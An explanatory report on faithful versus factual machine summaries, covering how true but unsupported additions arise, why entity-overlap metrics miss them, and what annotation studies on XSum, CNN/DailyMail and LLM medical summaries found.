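# True but unsupported statements in machine-written summaries, and why checking names and numbers does not catch them

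## What is the difference between a faithful summary and a true one?

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to condense a text, called the source, into a shorter one that keeps its main information. The source might be a news article or a patient's notes. Most people who read the summary will never open the source, so they depend on the program to preserve its meaning. Programs that write their own sentences sometimes get things wrong, and sometimes add a statement that is true but appears nowhere in the source. For example, a program summarising a report about the Eiffel Tower may mention Paris when the report never did.

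*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes two broad ways to build a summariser. Extractive methods assemble the summary from passages of the source, usually whole sentences. Abstractive methods may use new words and phrases, as a person writing an abstract would. Extraction is easier, and most older systems relied on it, but only a program that composes its own text can paraphrase, generalise or use real-world knowledge.

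The trouble comes from real-world knowledge. A program that can only copy cannot add an outside fact, though it can still mislead, for instance by copying a sentence whose "he" now seems to refer to someone else. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, normally write abstractively. They also hold a great deal of parametric knowledge, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which is stored in the model's weights during training rather than read in the source.

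### Two tests that can disagree

A summary is faithful if every claim appears in or follows from the source, and factual if every claim is true, whether or not the source mentions it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a human annotation study of early neural summarisers. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopted the same split in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, and warned that some papers measure "factuality" against the source, which makes it a synonym for faithfulness.

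An invented source might consist of one sentence: "The Eiffel Tower closed on Tuesday because of a strike." A summary of it could be faithful and true, faithful but false, unfaithful but true, or unfaithful and false.

| Sentence in the summary | What really happened | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower closed on Tuesday because of a strike. | As in the source | Yes | Yes |
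| The Eiffel Tower in Paris closed on Tuesday because of a strike. | As in the source | No | Yes |
| The Eiffel Tower closed on Tuesday because of a bomb threat. | As in the source | No | No |
| The Eiffel Tower closed on Tuesday because of a strike. | It closed on Monday; the source has the wrong day | Yes | No |

The sentence with "in Paris" is a true but unsupported statement, which makes it factual but not faithful. The bottom row repeats the top one word for word, but in this case the reporter got the day wrong, so the summary is faithful but false. If the summariser had silently corrected the day to Monday, its sentence would have been true but unfaithful, like the one about Paris, although most people would feel that contradicting an article is more serious than adding a place name to it.

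Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, offer a test for faithfulness alone. A statement s is faithful to a source passage P if an ordinary listener would agree to "According to P, s". If an article says the Eiffel Tower closed on Tuesday, then "According to the article, the Eiffel Tower closed on Tuesday" is correct even if the tower closed on Monday. They deliberately leave the reliability of the source to other measures.

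In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) also distinguish accuracy with respect to a given document from accuracy with respect to the world. They class summarising as the first kind and bar a model from using outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. A follow-up, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the two are different abilities. It scored fifteen models both on keeping to a supplied document and on answering factual questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 got 36.2% on the document test and 57.1% from memory, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 69.9% and 30.7%. The gap between one model's two scores means little, since the tests use different questions and scoring, but it is harder to explain in that way why Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than o3 on the document test and worse from memory.

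### Entailment, and the central case in notation

The definition of "faithful" uses the phrase "follows from", and the technical word for this relation is entailment. For logicians, one text entails another if the second is true in every possible circumstance in which the first is true. People who build language software usually use a weaker standard. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, describes a contest for programs that detect entailment. Under its rule, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader of the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

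Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, which introduces a set of hand-labelled summaries called VeriGray, give the clearest notation. Let D be the source document, E everything known about the world outside it, and s a sentence of the summary. The symbol ⊨ stands for "entails", ⊭ for "does not entail" and ¬s for the denial of s. Leaving aside sentences that contain no factual claim and sentences with several readings, each sentence falls under one of these headings:

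- Supported: D ⊨ s. Ding and colleagues divide these sentences further, according to whether the source contains an equivalent of each event, relation and state in s or only implies some of them.
- Contradicting: D ⊨ ¬s.
- Fabricated: D entails neither s nor ¬s, and adding E does not help, so (D ∪ E) ⊭ s. The bomb threat belongs here.
- Out-Dependent: the source alone is not enough, but the source together with world knowledge is.

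The last of these is the central case:

$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad (D \cup E) \models s$$

Their example is a newspaper article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The article says that in 1963 he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and that in 1986 he collected his sixth. A model's summary credited him with winning the Masters Tournament six times. That is correct, and obvious to anyone who follows golf, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. A reader who doesn't follow golf could not learn it from the article.

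E does not include knowledge of language. Ding and colleagues treat vocabulary, grammar and ordinary conversational meaning as part of the document, so a summary may write "walkout" for "strike" without outside knowledge. This seems right, but the line between knowledge of language and outside knowledge still has to be drawn, and "in Paris" is a borderline case. Under the annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which concern descriptions of images, annotators should accept "a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower is visible in the background, but mark "a beach in Thailand" as an error when the picture shows a generic tropical beach.

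The contest rule from Bentivogli and colleagues is also lenient, but its verdict depends on how finely a sentence is divided. It permits background knowledge as long as that knowledge doesn't entail the hypothesis by itself. "The Eiffel Tower in Paris closed on Tuesday" passes because general knowledge doesn't include the Tuesday closure. As a separate claim, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" fails because it is true regardless of the article. Under the definition of Ding and colleagues, both versions need E and are Out-Dependent. From here on, this report follows their stricter definition and calls a statement unsupported if the reader needs a fact about the world that the source doesn't supply.

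Current practice is mostly strict as well. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a paper on human judgements of faithfulness, includes a prompt for a detector, meaning a program or model that judges whether a source supports its summary. The prompt tells the model to accept a sentence only if every factual claim in it is "directly supported by, or trivially entailed by" the source. It allows paraphrase, and the model must answer "not faithful" when in doubt. The model has to judge which entailments are trivial.

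Ding and colleagues assume that D and E do not contradict each other, because in classical logic a contradictory set of statements entails every statement, and the bomb threat would then count as supported by D and E together. Their notation therefore does not cover a source whose mistakes contradict E, such as the article with the wrong day. For that article, the two facts have to be written separately, as D ⊨ s and E ⊨ ¬s.

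### One word for the untrue and the unsupported

Much of the literature discusses this under the term "hallucination", whose meaning has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the input text. In summarising, it came to mean content that the source did not support, whether or not it was true. As language models became more capable and people began asking them questions without supplying a document, it came to mean fluent statements that are false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it this way, for "plausible falsehoods". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, report that there is still no consensus on the definition. They want to reserve the term for wrong answers that a model gives without any sign of doubt,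 and found that only 35% of the recent hallucination papers they audited define it as a confident or plausible error.

Liu and colleagues use a small example to show how much faithfulness and truth can differ. A model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might call it correct.

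Liu and colleagues' remedy is to have evaluators specify a reference world for every evaluation and count any claim that is false in that world as a hallucination. For summarising, the reference world is the source, and outside knowledge may not override it. This handles contradictions well, but it is less clear how it treats "in Paris". The scheme allows a claim to be true, false or unknown. The article neither confirms nor denies that the tower is in Paris, so the claim would be unknown and therefore not a hallucination. But Liu and colleagues also stipulate that the article is a complete description of events, which, taken literally, makes anything missing from it false, including "in Paris".

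True but unsupported statements also go by several names. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, call them factual hallucinations. In their example, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the machine's summary correctly expands this to European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Other papers use "benign hallucination" or "world knowledge", and Ding and colleagues use "Out-Dependent". These labels don't mean exactly the same thing. "Benign", for example, usually implies that a reader would welcome the addition, which is a judgement about usefulness, not support. Here, "unfaithful" means unsupported, "false" means untrue, and "hallucination" appears only where a paper's own label contains it.

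### XSum and CNN/DailyMail

Most of the early evidence comes from two collections of news articles. Each article has a human-written reference summary, which a summariser learns to imitate in training or which researchers use to score its output.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built the XSum dataset from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. BBC articles begin with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues used that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. The sources average 431 words and the summaries 23.

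CNN/DailyMail is larger and its summaries are longer. The version See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs. Its articles average 781 tokens (roughly, words or punctuation marks), and its summaries average 56 tokens in three or four sentences. *XL-Sum* (2021) explains that each reference summary merges the bullet-point highlights that the news site published with the article.

XSum and CNN/DailyMail differ greatly in how closely their summaries follow the source. Narayan and colleagues found that about 36% of the words in XSum's reference summaries never occur in the article, compared with 17% for both the CNN and the Daily Mail portions of CNN/DailyMail. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures were 83% and about 54%. Copying therefore works well on CNN/DailyMail. When See and colleagues used the first three sentences of each article as its summary, the result scored slightly higher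 than their best abstractive model on ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap with the reference summary. The same method scores very badly on XSum.

Once the opening sentence is removed from an XSum article, the remaining text may lack facts that the "summary" contains. A journalist writes that sentence to introduce the story and has no reason to repeat all of it further down. In the sample pair that Narayan and colleagues print, a light aircraft makes an emergency landing "on a beach in Portugal". Their abridged article places the beach in Caparica, south-west of Lisbon, but doesn't name the country. As in the Eiffel Tower case, the summary includes a true detail that the text doesn't state. Here a human wrote the summary, and a model trained on the pair would learn to add such details too.

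### Where the material of an error comes from

Unfaithful statements can also be either intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic error misuses material from the source. An extrinsic addition, which may be true or false, is material that a reader can neither find in the source nor infer from it. "In Paris" and the bomb threat are both extrinsic additions.

If the invented source also included the sentence "Staff at the Louvre have called a strike for Friday," a summary in which the Eiffel Tower closes on Friday would contain an intrinsic error, because it wrongly combines details that are all in the source. Such a mix-up can still be true. "The Louvre closed on Tuesday" does not follow from the source, but the Louvre closes on Tuesdays anyway. Maynez and colleagues explicitly allow for this, as they classify factual hallucinations as either intrinsic or extrinsic.

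A source supports paraphrases of what it says and valid inferences from it, even when their wording appears nowhere in the text. "A walkout shut the Eiffel Tower on Tuesday" is a paraphrase that changes the source's words without adding a claim. A valid inference states something the source implies but doesn't say. One of the articles that Ding and colleagues used reports that the city of Eugene was chosen to host the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, as Osaka had been for the 2007 event. A summary may conclude that this was not the first time a host had been chosen without bidding, though the article never says so. Some inferences also depend on a fact the source doesn't give. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but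 the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

Ji and colleagues define the two terms differently. They call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor refute it. The two definitions usually agree, but they classify one example from Maynez and colleagues differently. In that example, a summary described the politician Zac Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues count the phrase as intrinsic because it recombines material from the article. But they object only that the article doesn't confirm it, which would make it extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition. This report uses the definition based on source material, because what a simple check can catch depends on whether the offending words occur in the source.

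The simplest such check covers entities, meaning named people, places and organisations. Many studies, including that of Cao and colleagues, also count dates and numbers. A summary has entity faithfulness if every entity in it also occurs in the source. This can be checked by listing the entities in the summary and searching the source for each, without working out what either text means. "Paris" fails the check even though it is true. "The Eiffel Tower closed on Friday" passes, and so does the bomb threat, because every name and number in it is also in the source.

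## How can a summary get every name and number right and still be unfaithful?

Researchers usually report the entity check as a fraction. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, write N(h) for the number of entities in the machine's summary and N(h ∩ s) for the number of those that also occur in the source. The entity score is then

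$$\text{prec}_s = \frac{N(h \cap s)}{N(h)}$$

A program called a named-entity recogniser finds the names, and a matching rule determines which ones count as present in the source. In one of their examples, a summariser wrote that people in Italy and the Netherlands were likely to drink fewer cups of coffee than people in the UK. The article mentions Italy and the Netherlands but not the UK, so the sentence scores 2/3. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, still list the score among the standard measures, though they object that it reduces faithfulness to a single overlap figure.

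### Scoring three examples

The phrase "former London mayoral candidate", discussed above, comes from a summary of an article about the Conservative Party choosing Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London. Maynez and colleagues print several systems' summaries of that article. One of them, "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", is faithful. Counting each name once, it scores 2/2, because Zac Goldsmith and London are both in the article. The summary with the unconfirmed "former" contains the same two names and also scores 2/2. Another system's summary opens with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". That phrase scores 2/2 as well, because the article mentions Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival, but Khan had not yet been mayor. A perfect score therefore does not show that a summary is faithful, since the faithful, unconfirmed and plainly wrong examples here all receive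 one.

A true statement can also score badly, and how badly depends on the matching rule. In Cao and colleagues' example, the summary expands "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" and later mentions Europe. Suppose the recogniser picks out three entities: European Commission, Jean-Claude Juncker and Europe. If the full name has to occur in the source, only Europe passes, and the score is 1/3.

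Nan and colleagues use a looser rule so that "Obama" counts as a match for "Barack Obama". A name of several words counts as present if any part of it occurs in the source, ignoring capital letters and excluding matches on words like "the". Under this rule, "Juncker" in the article is enough to match "Jean-Claude Juncker", and "European" in "European Parliament" is enough to match "European Commission". The score rises from 1/3 to 3/3, even though the article gives neither Juncker's job nor his first name. The rule also accepts invented names. Yet another system turned Goldsmith into "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", who does not exist, and the name passes because "Goldsmith" is in the article.

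Other true additions fail under either rule. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (Xiao and Carenini, 2022) describes an article about a statue in Portsmouth. A model's summary placed the statue in Hampshire, the county Portsmouth is in. This addition is like putting the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and "Hampshire" shares no word with the article. So under the looser rule, whether a true addition lowers the score depends on whether it happens to share a word with something in the source.

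Someone who wants strict faithfulness would say that Juncker's title and Hampshire deserve their low scores. But a strictly faithful summary can score badly too. Suppose an article reports that three people died in a fire and two more died later in hospital, and the summary reads "Five people died." This follows from the article, yet if numbers count as entities, "five" is missing from the source and the score is 0/1. A perfect score is therefore necessary neither for truth nor for faithfulness. (When Nan and colleagues used their check to clean training data, they left out dates, times and numerals, because people write them in too many different ways to match reliably.)

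Entity scores can vary a great deal with the rule used to calculate them. Nan and colleagues report that about 79% of the entities in XSum's reference summaries occur in the article. Xiao and Carenini, using the same recognition software and what looks like the same formula, report about 40%. For CNN/DailyMail, the two figures are about 97% and 80%. Differences in matching and in the types of entity counted probably explain most of these gaps, so an entity score is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives its rule.

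An addition can also contain no entity. Suppose a nurse writes, "Bedtime insulin raised from 10 to 14 units," and a program summarises this as "The patient, who has diabetes, now takes 14 units of insulin at bedtime instead of 10." Both numbers are in the note, so the score is 2/2. The words "who has diabetes" contain no person, place, organisation, date or number, so an ordinary recogniser ignores them, though one built for medical text might mark diseases and catch the addition. The statement is probably true, since most people who take insulin have diabetes. But the note doesn't state it, and hospitals also give insulin to some patients without diabetes whose blood sugar rises during a severe illness. If the summary were just "The patient, who has diabetes, is taking more insulin," it would contain no entities, and the score would be 0/0, which is undefined.

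### How much error lies outside the names?

To find out how common such errors are, someone has to compare summaries with their sources and classify the errors. Goyal and Durrett (2021) did this in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, using four classes. Their examples come from an article about an Australian court case over the iPad, in which Paul Anastassiou is Apple's lawyer and Telstra is a phone company.

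- Entity errors are wrong names, quantities or dates. "Paul Telstra" fuses the lawyer with the phone company.
- Event errors are wrong claims about what happened or who did it. One example invents a press conference. Another has the lawyer never claiming something, when in the article it was Apple that had never claimed it.
- Noun-phrase errors are other mistakes in noun phrases, such as an invented or misplaced description. "Former" in "former London mayoral candidate" would presumably go here.
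- Other errors include ungrammatical, repetitive and badly garbled text.

They also marked every error outside the last class as intrinsic or extrinsic. In 100 summaries of XSum articles by BART, a neural text generator that was then among the best summarisers, 60% of the errors were extrinsic and 40% intrinsic. The entity score would miss nearly all the intrinsic errors, because they rarely contain a name that the source lacks. It would also miss extrinsic errors that add no new name, like the press conference.

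These percentages are approximate because the sample is small and the judgements are difficult. Goyal and Durrett labelled the same 50 summaries and agreed on which words were errors 74% of the time. When they marked the same words, they agreed on the class of error 84% of the time.

By contrast, only 14% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries, which came from ten older systems, contained an error. Most of the errors were intrinsic and concerned events, and they typically arose when a system shortened a sentence or merged two. In one article, two boys from Delaware were in hospital after a trip to the U.S. Virgin Islands. The summary used place names from the article but described the boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands".

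*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) provides larger numbers. Its benchmark, AggreFact, pools nine existing sets of human judgements, including the one just described. For the sets with detailed labels, the researchers reduced the various schemes to two main classes. A noun-phrase error is in a subject, an object or the object of a preposition. A predicate error is in the main verb or in adverbs closely tied to it, as in a summary where an MP "has resigned from his constituency", which the article does not report. They added a class for sentences that are entirely wrong. The table counts unfaithful summaries that contain just one type of error.

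| Type of error | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase, intrinsic | 196 | 183 |
| Noun phrase, extrinsic | 434 | 220 |
| Predicate, intrinsic | 113 | 60 |
| Predicate, extrinsic | 181 | 129 |
| Whole sentence, intrinsic | 17 | none listed |
| Whole sentence, extrinsic | 197 | none listed |
| Total | 1,138 | 592 |

Noun phrases account for 55% of the XSum cases and 68% of the CNN/DailyMail cases. These shares are higher than those for wrong names alone because noun phrases also include ordinary nouns and their descriptions.

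By a rough estimate, an entity score would miss 507 of the 1,138 XSum summaries (45%) and 372 of the 592 CNN/DailyMail summaries (63%). These totals add the intrinsic errors to the extrinsic predicate errors. They could be too high, because for some of the data Tang and colleagues classed any marked passage containing a verb as a predicate error, even if it also contained a new name. They could also be too low, because many extrinsic noun phrases, like "who has diabetes", involve no name. About 90% of these summaries came from systems older than BART and its contemporaries.

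Annotators also disagree a lot about types of error. Tang and colleagues found that two teams that labelled the same XSum summaries arrived at very different distributions of error types. So the estimate supports "a large part of the error", but little that is more precise.

### The case for checking names

Several researchers have found that summarisers make mistakes most often with names. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), which introduced the FactCC detector, reports that the most common errors were wrong entity names, numbers and pronouns, while negation and common-sense errors were less frequent. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles and found that the source did not support about 30% of the entities. Only 55 entities, or 2%, were intrinsic errors.

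Looking up names also finds a lot of unsupported material with little effort, at least on XSum. When Cao and colleagues set those 55 aside and checked whether each remaining entity occurred in the article, the result matched the human label for unsupported entities 93% of the time. Their more elaborate method did no better.

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) is the largest study of error types from this period. Three annotators judged each of 2,250 summaries, written by five systems for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum. They found errors in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail ones. The most common types on XSum were material from outside the article and entity errors. On CNN/DailyMail they were entity errors and coreference errors, where a pronoun or similar expression refers to the wrong thing or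 to nothing.

This supports checking names less strongly than it seems to, because the entity score often misses what FRANK calls an "entity error". Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate their error classes with a short text. In it, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014, and scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely that year. The scores below count diseases, organisations, countries and years.

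| Class of error | Example | Entity score |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." | 3/3 |
| Entity | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." | 3/3 |
| Circumstance | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." | 3/3 |
| Out of article | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." | 1/2 |

The entity error gets a perfect score because COVID-19 is in the text, even though the summary attaches it to the wrong event. Only China is missing from the text. So even if most errors involve names, looking up the names won't necessarily find them. Nan and colleagues recognised this limit, describing wrong relations between entities as "much harder to identify" and leaving them to future work.

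On CNN/DailyMail, Nan and colleagues found that over 99% of the entities in BART's summaries occurred in the article, while Pagnoni and colleagues found an error in 27% of BART's summaries. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams used different samples and Nan and colleagues had removed reference sentences with unmatched names from theirs, but a name check can catch very little when 99% of entities already match. Pagnoni and colleagues also found that errors linking several statements, such as coreference errors and events in the wrong order, made up a larger share of the errors for BART and another pre-trained model than for the other systems. The two pre-trained models did better mostly by making fewer errors within single statements.

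### Detectors trained on swapped names

A detector could compare whole statements instead of names, but training it requires examples of unfaithful summaries, and human labels are expensive. The 2019 FactCC paper therefore created errors in correct sentences by swapping an entity, a number or a pronoun, inserting a negation, or adding noise.

Goyal and Durrett tested how well training on manufactured errors prepares a detector for real ones. They trained three detectors this way and scored them by balanced accuracy, which weights faithful and unfaithful summaries equally, so guessing scores 50%. The detectors scored between 94% and 96% on new manufactured errors in XSum summaries. On 500 summaries that people had labelled, most of them written by real summarisers, they scored 50.9%, 51.2% and 53.6%, hardly better than guessing. The same method worked better on CNN/DailyMail, where the detectors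 scored between 72% and 77% on real summaries.

Two other findings suggest that the swapped names are only part of the problem. Goyal and Durrett also trained detectors on errors made by a paraphrasing program, which could change much more than names, but these did no better on XSum (between 52% and 54%). Both methods also treat the human-written reference summaries as correct, yet Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that about three-quarters of those in XSum contain unsupported material. The detectors may have learned from these labels to accept additions that sound true.

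Training on 2,000 human-labelled XSum examples raised the best score to 78.7%. The training didn't help on CNN/DailyMail, where the best detector trained on those examples scored 55.9%. Detectors seem to learn the errors typical of one collection, which depend on how closely its summaries follow their sources.

A detector that compares meanings can sometimes catch a wrong verb, which a check of names would miss. Errors outside names are not necessarily harder for such a detector to catch. Tang and colleagues tested QAFactEval, which generates questions from a summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers. On XSum, it caught 70% of the summaries with an extrinsic predicate error and 55% of those with an extrinsic noun-phrase error. On CNN/DailyMail, it caught 64% and 79%, respectively.

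### Conclusions that become broader

Large language models make a subtler change when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. According to one abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. In its summary, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The drug and disease are correct, but the summary omits the dose, the comparison and the time limit, and presents one trial's result as a general fact.

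They looked for three such changes:

- The summary drops a limit on who or what the result applies to, so that a finding about the participants in a study becomes a claim about a whole category of people or things.
- It moves a result from the past tense to the present. "The treatment reduced pain" becomes "the treatment reduces pain."
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

They tested the newer models in March 2025 on 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of these already drew a general conclusion, which left 80 that a summary could broaden. The table shows how many of the 80 each model broadened, first with a plain request for a summary and then with one that added "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

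| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Of the models in the table that Peters and Chin-Yee tested both with and without a request for accuracy, all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the request. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may prompt it, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this.

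They also had three models, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, summarise 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

How serious this is depends partly on how one judges the change of tense. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract had "did not result in significantly more". Many editors would accept that as normal style. New recommendations are harder to excuse, but they were the rarest change in the older models, for which Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown. In GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of 200 abstracts under the plain request, they counted 51 changes to a general category,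 41 changes of tense and 5 new recommendations.

They did not check whether the broader claims were true. Dulaglutide may well be safe and effective for young people in general. If so, the model's sentence is true but unsupported, and checking names would not catch it.

### What language models miss as detectors

Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, also tested more than twenty language models as detectors, using errors designed to be hard to spot. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus replace one short passage in a correct summary so that the summary no longer agreed with its source. GPT-4 Turbo then sorted the edits, and they discarded as trivial any that only changed a date or number or substituted a word of opposite meaning. This left 2,121 unfaithful summaries, which they mixed with 2,120 faithful ones. Edits that changed names could remain, so the test isn't limited to errors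 outside entities.

The best models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged about 73% of the summaries correctly, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 had scored 82% on an earlier benchmark built from less selective edits. Like the swapped names, these errors are artificial, so the same lesson applies. Some of the labels are also probably wrong, since human annotators in a pilot did not confirm that every edit had made the summary unfaithful.

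A correct verdict did not always mean that the model had found the error. Thorat and colleagues also asked the models to explain what was wrong. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 0.49 on a combined measure of detection and explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 350 faulty explanations the researchers examined, 45% pointed to an unrelated part of the text as the error.

Every model classified the same 60 unfaithful summaries as faithful. Thorat and colleagues read these summaries and found mainly information with no basis in the source, wrong inferences from information in the source, and slight shifts in meaning. The diabetes example is an error of the first kind, and the broadened drug trial is a slight shift in meaning.

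## How many unsupported statements turned out to be true in early neural summarisers?

Most of the error counts above include every unsupported statement, true or not. Two teams checked whether the unsupported material in summaries of XSum articles was true. Maynez and colleagues found that about a tenth of their best system's unfaithful summaries were true. Cao and colleagues found that about half of the names, dates and numbers that BART had added were true.

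The models are now old, but researchers still use the labels. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) describes Cao and colleagues' collection as the only one the paper's authors know of that marks true additions in summaries.

### One verdict per summary

Maynez and colleagues picked 500 articles at random from XSum's test set. Four systems summarised each article in a single sentence:

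- the pointer-generator of See and colleagues, which can copy words from the source
- the convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues introduced with XSum
- a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained only on XSum
- the same kind of Transformer, but starting from BERT, a model that had already learned from a large amount of general text.

The human references brought the total to 2,500 summaries. Three trained annotators compared each one with its article, marked any words the article did not support, and labelled those words intrinsic or extrinsic.

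In a second round, three annotators judged whether the systems' unfaithful summaries were true, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary passed only if they found evidence for everything in it, and it failed if it contradicted the article. (So a summary that silently corrected an article's mistake, like the one about the Eiffel Tower closing on Monday, would have failed.)

| Writer | Faithful | Unfaithful | With intrinsic errors | With extrinsic additions | Unfaithful but true |
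|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 24.7% | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% | 2.6% |
| Convolutional network | 21.5% | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% | 5.4% |
| Transformer, XSum only | 20.7% | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% | 4.6% |
| Transformer with BERT | 26.9% | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% | 7.8% |
| Journalists (references) | 23.1% | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% | not checked |

Each percentage is a share of one writer's 500 summaries, and some summaries have both intrinsic errors and extrinsic additions. A summary counts as unfaithful only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common, and as true only if all three judged it true.

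The system with BERT did best on both tests, but 73.1% of its summaries were unfaithful, and only 11% of those were true (7.8% of all its summaries). Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of this system's unsupported material was wrong, but in their detailed results, 89.7% of its summaries with extrinsic additions were not judged true. For the four systems together, the figure was 94%. "Wrong" is also a little too strong, because these figures include summaries that the annotators disagreed about or could not verify.

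Across the four systems, about 6% of the summaries with intrinsic errors, where the unsupported material came from the article, were true. The share was also about 6% for summaries with extrinsic additions, where the material came from outside the article.

Requiring all three annotators to agree affects the results for faithfulness more than those for truth. Their agreement on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.67 and 0.73 for marking unsupported words and between 0.88 and 0.91 for judging truth. The second round covered 1,869 of the systems' 2,000 summaries, but only about 1,531 were unfaithful by the unanimous standard. The other 340 or so presumably contain something that only one or two annotators marked, or that they marked in different places. These summaries count as faithful in the table. If one annotator's mark were enough, 93%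 of the systems' summaries would be unfaithful instead of 77%.

Some of these disputed summaries may well contain true additions, because an addition is easiest to overlook when it is obviously true. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting them. A journalist summarising it might write "President Obama", and many readers would not notice that the article never called him that.

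### The journalists' own additions

The journalists' sentences were unfaithful about as often as the systems'. They had fewer intrinsic errors than any system's but more extrinsic additions, as one would expect of sentences written to open an article.

Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists who wrote the reference summaries had their facts right, so they did not check whether the unsupported material in them was true. If the journalists were right, about three-quarters of the reference summaries contain true but unsupported material, compared with at most 7.8% of any system's summaries.

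Newer evidence from other collections makes this presumption more plausible. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of recent language models by splitting each summary into small claims and checking them against outside sources. The human summaries scored higher, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. On the SciNews collection, the human summaries scored below the average of five models when only the source counted as evidence, but recovered when outside sources counted too. We would expect this if the human writers had added true facts, but it doesn't show that every addition in XSum's references is true.

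### One verdict per name, date or number

Cao and colleagues labelled individual entities instead of whole summaries so that they could train a detector to tell true additions from false ones. They used 800 BART summaries of articles chosen at random from XSum's test set. A named-entity recogniser picked out the entities, and the annotators added any it had missed.

Two of the researchers and three graduate students did the labelling. For each entity, they first checked whether the article alone supported the way the summary used it. If not, they searched Wikipedia or Google. If they found nothing to prove or disprove it, they labelled it non-factual. If an entity came from the article but the summary used it wrongly, they labelled it an intrinsic error.

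| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.9% |
| Total | 2,838 | 100% |

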